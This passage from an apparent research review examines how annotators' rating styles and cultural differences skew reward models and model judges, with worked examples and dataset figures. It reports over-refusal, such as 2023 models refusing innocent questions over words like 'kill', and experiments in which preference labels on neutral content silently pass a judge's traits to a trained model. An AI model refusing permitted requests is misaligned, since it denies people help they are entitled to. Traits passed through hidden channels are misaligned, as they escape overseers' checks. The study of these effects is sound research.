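More data would not help, since the model would be predicting its labels correctly. Testing it on held-out labels would not reveal the problem either if the same pools had produced them. To separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the language, annotators from both pools have to rate prompts in both languages.

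Comparisons remove much of this error. When one pool judges both responses to a prompt, its offset cancels out. Differences in slope remain if the developer uses preference strength. Offsets also remain if the choice of pool depends on the response, for example if a safety team rates the refusals and a general team rates the helpful answers.

A related problem can arise when annotators write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialist topics and also prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor technical answers to specialist questions, even when a layperson asks them. Similarly, if the people who ask about drugs are mostly nurses who prefer frank answers, their choices are weak evidence of how other users would judge those answers.

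A large public dataset shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of differences in annotators' ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and coding tasks, and the company Translated managed those for tasks in languages other than English. Preferences in the Scale AI sets clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those in the multilingual set clustered around no preference.

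Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators, directly or indirectly, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. These prompts came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, but so did the coding prompts, for which annotators' preferences were strong. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where preferences clustered around zero, so the vendor can't be the whole explanation either. The researchers had filtered out unsafe prompts, so these differences would not have directly taught a model which harmful requests to refuse.

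### From the reward to refusal

The main model refuses more often when refusals earn higher rewards than helpful answers. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for training that penalizes drifting from the starting model. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Real training only approximates this formula.

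The next table uses a harmless prompt, for which helping is worth 2 units more than refusing, and a harmful prompt, for which refusing is worth 2 units more. The starting model makes the wrong choice 20% of the time on each, and β is 1.

| Distortion in the reward | Refuses the harmless prompt | Complies with the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% |
| Same offset for both answers | 3% | 3% |
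| Differences halved | 8% | 8% |
| Differences stretched by half | 1% | 1% |
| Refusals score 1.5 too high | 13% | 0.7% |
| Helpful answers score 1.5 too high | 0.7% | 13% |

Compressed ratings make both errors more common because they weaken the signal. Stretched ratings appear to help only because this example assumes that the reward model orders the answers correctly. If the order is wrong, stretching makes the mistake worse. Suppose 10 points on the 0–100 scale equal one unit of reward, and the reward model has learned reversed scores for that harmless prompt, with 65 for refusing and 60 for helping. Refusals of the prompt would then rise from 20% before training to 29%, or to 40% if the developer also halved β.

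An offset that annotators apply equally to all responses can still favor refusals, because ratings can't fall below the bottom of the scale. Suppose that, in the earlier threshold model, a refusal has a latent harm of −3 and a mild helpful answer has one of −0.8. Lowering the neutral annotator's thresholds by 0.4 raises the helpful answer's average rating by 0.37 on the 0–4 harm scale, but raises the refusal's by only 0.08, because the refusal still usually gets a 0. The gap between their average harm ratings grows from 1.17 to 1.46. Severe annotators, or acquiescent ones asked whether a response "is harmful", could therefore raise over-refusal even if they don't particularly like refusals. Lenient annotators would narrow the gap and make unsafe compliance more likely.

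Over-refusal can also have causes unrelated to ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that several prominent models released in 2023 refused innocent questions because of words such as "kill", a complaint people made especially about Llama 2's chat models. It argues that blaming the training method itself for these failures is inaccurate.

### When annotators disagree

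*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that standard reward models separate the scores of two responses about as widely when annotators disagree over which is better as when they agree. Ideally, the scores would be similar when annotators disagree. The result held even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. The study used two datasets with several annotators per comparison, in which 39% and 24% of pairs showed diverging preferences.

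The size of the gap between scores also did not help identify the disputed pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, standard models trained on these datasets achieved 0.44 to 0.49. Models that predicted a spread of opinions as well as an average achieved 0.58 to 0.65.

Most of the disagreements were about things like length, format or an unclear prompt, but some were about whether to comply or refuse. If one pool of annotators finds a request acceptable and another does not, a reward model may learn a firm preference for whichever side has slightly more labels. Zhang and colleagues treat most disagreements as real differences in taste. But in one of their datasets, they inferred preferences from each annotator's ratings and called a preference significant if the ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. An annotator who rarely gives ratings away from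 the middle of the scale would seldom reach that threshold, however strongly they felt.

### Rating habits of model judges

Model judges fitted to human ratings should inherit their annotators' habits, as reward models do. The 2026 audits do not measure this directly, because they mostly tested general-purpose models that were given instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study offers a hint, because some of its prompts included example sentences with scores from the human raters. With the longest prompts, the judges' average deviation from those raters on toxicity fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on the 1–7 scale. The longer prompts also explained the scale in more detail, so the examples may not account for the whole drop. Closer agreement with a group of raters makes a judge more accurate only if that group uses the scale well.

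Judges also differ in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points, yet all 12 models had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score a model gives doesn't change its correlation with human scores, so a developer who checks only correlations would miss the difference in severity. On English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between two trained human raters. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made its scores more consistent but no more accurate.

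The toxicity results are more reassuring. Across 10 newer models and 12 combinations of prompt and scale, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges deviated from the human average by only 0.16 points out of a possible 6. This figure is not directly comparable with the essay result, because it is an average error and the essay result is the distance between two extremes. Toxic sentences may also be easier to score than essays. Changing only the rating scale could still shift a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Judges rated toxicity especially high on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

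*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that earlier studies also found that model judges bunch their scores near the center of the scale. This matches the preference for midpoints that *Plausible but Not Valid* found in models' survey answers. If the same thing happens with harm ratings, a reward model trained on them would learn differences in harm that are too small, and both over-refusal and unsafe compliance would rise. Judges asked to choose between two answers may have a different bias. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model judge pairs on which people disagreed about whether to refuse, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

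Adjusting for severity would not make model judges interchangeable with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models with eight human raters of news summaries, using a statistical model that accounts for each rater's severity and each group's thresholds. The two groups' estimates of a summary's quality had a correlation of 0.37. The ratings' remaining deviations from the statistical model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.15 between the groups, so the cases that were difficult for people mostly differed from those that were difficult for models.

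Replacing a judge partway through a project can also create confounding by assignment. In Sunkavalli's audit, a model's severity as a judge shifted by up to 133 points out of 1,000 between an older version and a newer one. If the older version scored the English data and the newer one scored the Hindi data, a reward model could learn that shift as a difference between the languages.

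## Country differences in safety ratings: style or judgment

When annotators in two countries rate the same answers differently, a reward model can learn the difference whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If the difference only reflects how people used the rating scale, it should be corrected so that the model does not learn it. Correcting a real disagreement about harm, however, would erase one country's judgment.

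### How much safety ratings vary with culture

Saakyan and colleagues estimated the effect of culture in the eight safety datasets they had found that included both demographic and geographic information. They sorted raters into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries along two axes based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. The zones don't always follow geography. For example, the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone.

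The researchers then fitted multilevel models, which separate differences between raters from differences between items. For graded ratings, the basic model is:

rating = overall average + rater's deviation + item's deviation + noise

Severe raters and harmful items both have positive deviations. Adding a constant for each cultural zone reduced the variance between raters by 5.08% on average, about as much as adding age, gender and ethnicity instead (5.25%).

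One dataset, CulturalFrames, raises that average; without it, the average reduction is 3.2%. CulturalFrames raters judged only images made for their own culture, so if one zone's images really were worse, its raters would seem more severe. After adjustment for demographics, culture still improved the predictions significantly in six of the eight datasets.

The same researchers also asked how many items a developer would wrongly label safe by leaving out part of the world. They divided countries into four quadrants by which side of each axis they fall on. On most graded scales, they counted any rating above 0 as a vote for "unsafe". They used these votes to calculate the probability that a majority of people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. For each quadrant, they multiplied this probability by the probabilities that majorities in the other three would call the item safe. If the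 result was above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, they classed the item as culturally sensitive.

| Dataset | Reduction in variance between raters | Culturally sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | 18.4% | Not calculated |
| PRISM | 1.4% | Not calculated |
| DICES-990 | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | 1.7% | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) |
| D3 | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | 0.4% | 11.1% |
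| Severity | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The figure of roughly 10% depends on the cutoff of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, about 3% of items qualify. Some items also qualify by chance. If two quadrants each have three raters, the minimum allowed, and every rater has an even chance of calling an item unsafe, the rule would class the item as culturally sensitive 22% of the time, even though the quadrants don't differ. Larger groups reduce the problem because fewer items then lie close enough to an even split for chance to have this effect.

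Davani, Díaz and colleagues introduced D3, the largest of these datasets by number of ratings, in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each to rate 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them.

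The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, was highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) and lowest in Oceania and the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Among individual countries, Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2 and China below 0.6. The differences between regions remained when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and socioeconomic status one at a time.

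Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in safety ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of an annotator's ratings, as it is of survey response styles.

For the same reason, countries can appear to agree less than they do. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate by having annotators from Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Africa label 1,580 posts as "hate" or "non-hate". Five people from each country labeled each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts.

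Any two countries, however, agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. To see how much of the disagreement on the other roughly 21% came from nationality, the researchers drew random groups of five from the 25 labels for each post. Two random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, so most of the disagreement between countries would have occurred even between groups of mixed nationality.

Some pairs of countries differed more clearly than others. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7% of posts, but Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%. Recruitment may account for part of this gap. Lee and colleagues hired the Australian, British and South African annotators through Prolific, the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Singaporeans through Tictag. Singapore and South Africa also had the lowest agreement among their own annotators. When annotators within a group disagree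 more, the group's majority label will match other groups' labels less often, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

### Why a higher rating is ambiguous

A group's higher ratings can mean that its members see more harm or that they need less harm to choose a high number. In the threshold model described earlier, a neutral annotator rates a response with latent harm 0.8 as a 3 or 4 with probability Φ(0.8 − 0.5), or 62%. A second annotator who perceives every response as 0.4 more harmful does so with probability Φ(1.2 − 0.5), or 76%. A third annotator perceives the same harm as the neutral one but has thresholds 0.4 lower, which gives Φ(0.8 − 0.1), also 76%.

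The second and third annotators would have identical probabilities for every rating of every response. Collecting more harm ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct, because both make the same predictions.

In Saakyan and colleagues' models, a zone's constant shows how far its raters' average lies from the others', but not whether response style or judgment explains the difference. The constant can also miss an extreme response style entirely, because raised and lowered ratings may cancel out in the zone's average.

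Their measure of culturally sensitive items can also count differences in style as differences in judgment. When any rating above 0 counts as unsafe, most people with a midpoint style would rate a mildly harmful response as unsafe and most people with an extreme style would not, even if everyone perceived the same harm. This can't fully explain the 10% figure, because the share was just as high in CREHate, whose binary labels have no endpoints or midpoint to favor. But groups can still set different thresholds between two categories.

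### What would separate style from judgment

Additional evidence has to come from ratings for which the two explanations make different predictions.

| Evidence | If the group sees more harm | If the group uses the scale differently |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of unrelated content, such as the clarity of recipes | No shift | A similar shift |
| Reversed wording | Higher for "harmful", lower for "harmless" | Higher for both, if the cause is acquiescence |
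| Reference items that all groups see alike | Same ratings as other groups | Different ratings |
| Test of measurement invariance | The same thresholds fit every group | Thresholds differ between groups |

A shift in a country's recipe ratings would be good evidence of a general rating habit, but the absence of one would not rule out a habit specific to harm. Annotators who rate recipes the same way as those in other countries might still give high harm ratings because a supervisor punishes missed harm more than false alarms.

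Reversed wording detects acquiescence but little else. Suppose one country's average is 0.4 higher than another's for "this response is harmful" and 0.2 lower for "this response is harmless". Acquiescence raises both averages equally, while greater perceived harm raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The acquiescence part is (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is perceived harm or rater severity. A symmetrical extreme style would not appear as acquiescence in this calculation.

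Reference items work only if every group really does see the same harm in them, and a developer's intuition is an unreliable guide. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of a comment calling the Catholic Church disgusting and asking when it would "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. A developer from the first group might have chosen it as a harmless reference item, and would then have mistaken the second group's judgment for a response style. (A later section explains how corrections use such items.)

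Measurement invariance means that people who perceive the same harm have the same chance of giving each rating, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can test it by fitting one model with the same thresholds for all groups and another with different thresholds for each group, then comparing how well they fit. In a related method, differential item functioning analysis, researchers match groups on their overall ratings and look for items that one group still rates higher.

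Neither method fully resolves the ambiguity. If one group rates every item higher by the same amount, matching on overall ratings removes the difference before the analysis begins. Researchers must also assume that at least some items work the same way in every group, which brings back the problem of choosing reference items.

Tests of this kind can also reveal that annotators understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They argue that a developer should respond to such a difference by improving the question, and that training models for different groups makes sense only if the groups' values differ. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, because someone can apply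 an unusual interpretation with perfect consistency.

Language models cannot yet replace human raters for this task. Saakyan and colleagues asked models to predict each quadrant's judgments. On D3, the only one of the three test datasets with judgments from all four quadrants, the models did not reliably beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". Models fine-tuned to find culturally sensitive items did somewhat better, so they could help a developer decide which items to send to raters in several countries.

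### Clues in the existing ratings

Published comparisons include partial versions of these tests, and some of the results are evidence against response style as the main explanation. In surveys, Brazilians and Indians choose the endpoints of scales unusually often. An ordinary extreme style should have lowered their average ratings in D3, because the comments were rated only about 1 out of 4 on average, and with most content near the bottom of the scale, such a style turns more 1s into 0s than 3s into 4s. However, the Brazilian and Indian averages were among the highest.

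The country differences could still come from a habit of favoring only the high end of the scale, or from lower thresholds for all content. D3 comes close to providing a test for the habit. Davani and colleagues gave participants five undeniably inoffensive control comments and removed anyone who failed this check. The ratings of these comments could have shown whether participants in some countries give higher numbers even when there is nothing to object to. But removing those who failed makes the habit harder to detect, because it discards some of the people most likely to have it.

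Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller among them, but most of the difference remained. The F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with what chance would produce, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. A definition can clarify both what counts as offensive and how much offense deserves the top rating, so the reduction fits either judgment or response style as an explanation.

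The strongest evidence for a difference in judgment comes from participants' moral views. After the rating task, participants completed a questionnaire with 36 statements about six moral concerns, each scored from 1 to 5. Davani and colleagues found that regions differed in both offensiveness ratings and moral scores. They then added each moral score to the model and found that care (avoiding emotional and physical harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) accounted for part of the regional difference in ratings.

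Individual values had a clearer effect on ratings than national averages did. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points. National averages for care and purity had no significant effect, although a test with only 21 countries could easily have missed one.

Response style could produce some of this relationship, because the moral scores are also self-ratings. Someone who likes high numbers might choose them for both moral statements and offensive comments. But such a habit should have appeared in all six moral scores, and the other four (equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority) did not significantly explain the regional differences. The relationship was also reversed in the region containing China, which would not be expected if annotators everywhere preferred high numbers.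 The moral explanation is better supported than the style explanation here, but care and purity accounted for only 0.034 and 0.007 rating points of the regional difference, compared with a gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions.

CREHate also suggests that countries disagree about content. Adding cultural zones reduced the variance between its raters by only 0.4%, so raters from different zones used the "hate" label about equally often once individual differences were taken into account. Yet their countries often disagreed about particular posts. A general habit would mainly change how often a country uses the label, but the main disagreement seems to be about which posts deserve it. The zones are coarse for this dataset, since they group Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States together. When Lee and colleagues compared individual countries, they did find that 8 of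 10 pairs differed significantly in how often they used the label.

Two of the researchers also examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts to see why people might disagree. They most often identified sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive subjects. Agreement was lower on posts collected for their local relevance, some of which mentioned a repealed Singaporean law or a South African political party. A rater who doesn't know what a post refers to may label it differently from a local without having different values or a different response style. The researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the posts and did not ask the annotators.

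### How different groups use the steps of a harm scale

A group's average rating on a 0–4 harm scale cannot show whether the group distinguishes between a 1, a 2 and a 3. Mishra and colleagues developed two measures of this, which they call responsiveness metrics. Both compare the group's ratings with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. The reference can come from experts who follow written guidelines or from crowd annotators outside the group.

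In the invented example below, two groups rate the same 500 items, of which experts consider 210 unsafe.

| Rating | Group A: items | Group A: unsafe | Group B: items | Group B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 2 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 3 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 4 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |

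Monotonic precision area measures ordering, or whether each higher rating makes it more likely that the experts consider the item unsafe. If *p*(*s*) is the share of items with rating *s* that the experts call unsafe, the contribution of that rating is:

*Y*(*s*) = Σ [*p*(*s*) − the highest share among ratings 0 to *i*], summed over *i* from 0 to *s* − 1

For a rating of 2 in group A, the calculation compares 40% with the share at 0 (10%) and then with the higher of the shares at 0 and 1 (20%). The contribution is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The contributions of all the ratings add up to 3.6 for group A and 2.8 for group B. Dividing by 6, the highest possible total on a five-point scale, gives final scores of 0.60 and 0.47. Group B scores lower because its 1s, 2s and 3s all mean the same thing. If the share fell as the rating rose, the formula would subtract points.

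Weighted recall area measures discrimination, or how well a group separates unsafe items from safe ones. For each rating, it multiplies the share of unsafe items that received that rating by the share of safe items that received a lower one. The sum of these products is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher rating than a randomly chosen safe item. It is 0.72 for group A and 0.76 for group B, so group B is slightly better at telling safe from unsafe, even though it barely uses the middle of the scale.

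The researchers combine the two measures with the harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low. It is 0.66 for group A and 0.58 for group B.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to DIVE, in which people rated how harmful AI-generated images were in combination with their prompts, and grouped the raters by ethnicity, age and gender. Against the expert reference, the East Asian and Latinx groups had the lowest ordering scores, but their discrimination scores were similar to other groups'. The experts were not consistently more likely to judge an image unsafe if its most common rating among East Asian raters was 3 than if it was 1.

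Group B shows how an extreme style could cause this pattern. A midpoint style might also cause it, because raters would put images of very different severity into the middle categories. But raters could also use the scale carefully and disagree with the experts about which moderately harmful images are worse. The measures can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers say that such methods cannot explain why groups differ.

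The results changed when the researchers used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead of the experts. The Black groups then had the lowest scores for both ordering and discrimination. A rater's response style should affect the scores whichever reference is used, so the change suggests that the groups disagree at least partly about content. The researchers suspect that the crowd's collective judgment misses harms that historically marginalized groups notice, while the experts' guidelines may cover them.

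These results compare ethnic groups rather than national workforces. Everyone who rated DIVE lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, so a rater of East Asian descent who grew up in London belongs to the same group as one who recently arrived from Seoul. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone did not significantly improve predictions of DIVE ratings after accounting for ethnicity, age and gender.

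Similar differences appear between groups not defined by geography. In a second dataset, of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, Mishra and colleagues found lower ordering scores among groups of raters who considered religion important. Groups of raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. Young people may have recognized more of the slang, since the comments came from websites they used heavily.

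### The regional test in PRISM

The most direct evidence against a country explanation comes from PRISM, which has participants from 75 countries. In Raj's analysis, described earlier, region did not significantly predict participants' offsets or slopes. Gender was the only significant predictor, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

Participants used the 0–100 scale very differently, but their region predicted little of these differences. Raj estimates that their offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the result is not due to a lack of variation.

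Several features of the test make a regional effect harder to find. A region can combine countries with opposite habits, such as China and Japan in the 10-country survey described earlier, and their differences would cancel out. Raj also corrected for running many tests, which reduces false positives but makes small effects easier to miss. The slope estimates were noisy for people who gave few ratings. For those with the fewest, the error variance was about four times the true variance between people, and this noise lowers the share of variation that any characteristic can explain.

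The participants were also volunteers who joined an online study and chose what to discuss with the chatbots. People who sign up for such studies may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. They may also resemble paid annotators in some ways, since both groups work online, but no vendor had trained them or set them targets. Because each person rated their own conversations, a regional difference in topics could hide a regional rating habit. If people in one region rated generously but asked questions that chatbots answered badly, their average might look ordinary.

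Finally, the scores measured how much people liked an answer, not how harmful it was. Saakyan and colleagues used PRISM's safety ratings instead and grouped people into cultural zones, mainly by birthplace. They found a significant effect of culture, but accounting for it reduced the variance between raters by only 1.4%, or 1.1% after adjusting for demographics. The two analyses disagree about whether the effect is significant, but in both, geography leaves nearly all of the variation between participants unexplained.

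An effect that small could still matter to a developer who hires hundreds of people in one country, because their shared tendency would not average out. But PRISM does not support calibrating annotators by nationality. A correction for each person would capture far more of the variation than a correction for each region.

### Inconsistent annotators as a rival explanation

Countries' ratings could also differ because some workforces contain more annotators who rate inconsistently. Random errors would make ratings noisier without changing the average, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings.

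In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

To measure inconsistency more broadly, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they calculated how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same person's ratings:

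inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set

A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. The ratio helps separate inconsistency from response style because neither an offset nor a slope affects it, as long as the ratings don't reach the ends of the scale. Adding a constant to all of someone's ratings leaves both variances unchanged, and doubling the distances between ratings multiplies both by four.

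The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. By comparison, the difference between the highest and lowest regions in D3 was 0.39 points on a 0–4 scale, or about 10 points out of 100. If 70% of one country's annotators and 30% of another's came from the less consistent half, their averages would differ by 0.4 × 13.19, or about 5 points, even if the countries did not differ in style or values.

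Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results suggest that filtering alone had a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and treated a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). The published 18.6% matches the sum of those 17 changes and the 11 that occurred when they drew only from the less consistent half.

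Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from how inconsistency is measured. Prompts within a theme are not equally harmful, so a person can have good reasons to rate them differently. A severe annotator might rate five prompts about self-harm between 90 and 100, because the scale allows nothing higher, while a lenient one rates the same prompts between 30 and 100. The lenient annotator would look less consistent, even if both ranked the prompts in the same order and would repeat their ratings exactly a week later.

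Asking annotators to rate some items twice would avoid this problem, because the two ratings should match no matter how harmful the item is. A developer could then compare countries using only annotators whose repeat ratings consistently match. If the gap between the countries disappeared, inconsistency would be the likely cause. If it remained, it could still reflect either style or judgment, since both can be consistent.

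Ghafouri and colleagues found no useful predictor of annotator inconsistency among race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. They did not test country, so it remains unknown whether inconsistency varies enough between national workforces to explain differences in their harm ratings.

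## What experiments show about trained models and refusal

Mishra and colleagues warn that response styles can lead to false refusals, but this appears to remain untested. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on labels with different response styles and count their refusals. The closest published experiments either train models on different people's ratings without counting refusals, or study refusals without varying the annotators.

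### Training on different people's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness and sensitivity, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that participants would see offensive answers as well as acceptable ones.

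German and American participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of any of the five qualities after adjustment for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. For toxicity, the odds that a German participant gave a higher rating were 0.93 times those of an American. The odds for men were 0.82 times those for women, a larger and statistically significant difference.

This is weak evidence that Germans and Americans use the scale in the same way. Before the analysis, Ali and colleagues merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", which hides most differences in extreme response style. They also excluded people who gave the same rating for all five qualities, which may have removed some very acquiescent participants along with the careless ones.

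Some acquiescence may have remained. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Ali and colleagues conclude that people can see good and bad qualities in the same answer, but a tendency to agree with every statement would also produce some of this overlap.

The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1, and two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50.

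| Rating scale | Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | All | −0.242 |
| Three points | All | −0.225 |
| Two categories | All except "neutral" | −0.198 |
| Five points | Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Five points | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five points | One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Five points | Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues created the shorter scales by merging participants' five-point answers, and people who see only two options might answer differently. The two-category version also had less data because it left out the neutral answers.

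The three-point version still provides evidence about extreme response style, because counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer removes the effect of how readily a person chooses the endpoint. The models improved slightly less with this version, whereas merging the answers should have improved the training data if endpoint answers had mostly reflected habit. The endpoints therefore probably carried some real information about toxicity.

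The comparison of ways to combine raters is harder to interpret because the training sets differed in size. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses, so the unanimous set contained only about 260, and its poor result may reflect a lack of data. But size can't explain why averaging reduced toxicity by 0.083 more than choosing one rater, since both methods leave a single label per response. Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement contains useful information. Averaging also cancels out some of each person's random error, which could produce the same result.

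Models also differed depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on the same number of men's ratings. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on a group's ratings of one of these two qualities had no significant effect on the other.

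Differences between groups of annotators can therefore affect the trained model, although the experiment doesn't show whether the groups differed in judgment or in how they used the scale. If all women's ratings were shifted by the same amount, the shift would cancel out when training compares their ratings. The effect more likely comes from which responses women considered toxic, or from men's lower ratings creating more ties at the bottom of the scale.

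The study cannot show what happens to refusals. All seven models were versions that other developers had modified to remove refusals or other safeguards, and the researchers measured toxicity but did not count refusals. A refusal is rarely toxic, so a model could have become less toxic by refusing more often or by answering more politely.

### Can a trait pass through neutral content?

Women and men may disagree about a sexist joke, so models trained on their ratings of such material unsurprisingly differ. But a response style also affects ratings of material unrelated to harm. Experiments with AI judges have tested whether labels on neutral content can transmit a judge's traits.

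Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had one copy of the model Qwen 2.5 7B write sequences of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers scored each sequence by how much more likely it was under the animal instruction than under a neutral one. In each group of five, they labeled the highest-scoring sequence "preferred" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". Training on these labels made the first copy more likely to choose that animal as its favorite, and swapping the labels made it less likely. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats and lions.

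Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge's scores alone can pass its preference to a trained model. Their models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a preference for one animal scored the output. They tested 48 combinations of model, text, animals and method of giving the judge its preference. Two combinations failed an initial check, and the preference passed to the trained model in 17 of the others. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, which was usually too little to change the model's answers. In some cases, judges that preferred rude or harsh answers also passed on those preferences.

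These results may not apply to human annotators. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, and people differ from a language model far more than two model families do from each other. Other experiments suggest that transfer doesn't always require a shared origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models with different architectures and training data, but those models learned from another model's outputs, which contain much more information than scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs with no apparent connection to a trait can instill it in different models, but the researchers had used a model to select the pairs for this purpose.

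No experiment has clearly shown that human annotators pass on national traits through neutral content. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trained reward models on PRISM ratings from individual countries, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico. It then tested whether each model ranked answers to opinion questions as people in that country did. PRISM includes conversations on controversial subjects, so a match could come from opinions people expressed openly. The test would be more relevant to refusal if it used harmful and harmless requests instead of opinion questions.

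A response style changes the ratings directly, so it can affect a model without a hidden channel. Some training methods remove part of that change. Kim and Choi used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

If a judge gives four answers scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, GRPO converts them to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A second judge who halves every score and adds 15 gives 16, 17, 18 and 19, which GRPO converts to the same values. A judge with an extreme style might give 0, 1, 9 and 10, which become −1.10, −0.88, 0.88 and 1.10. The order is still correct, but the two middle answers now count almost as much as the best and worst. GRPO therefore removes a judge's offset and slope, but not an uneven stretching of the scale. It also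 can't correct a reward model that has learned the wrong order.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest, a widely used set of 450 prompts, combines requests that only sound dangerous with similar requests that are dangerous. Researchers who use it have to decide which answers count as refusals.

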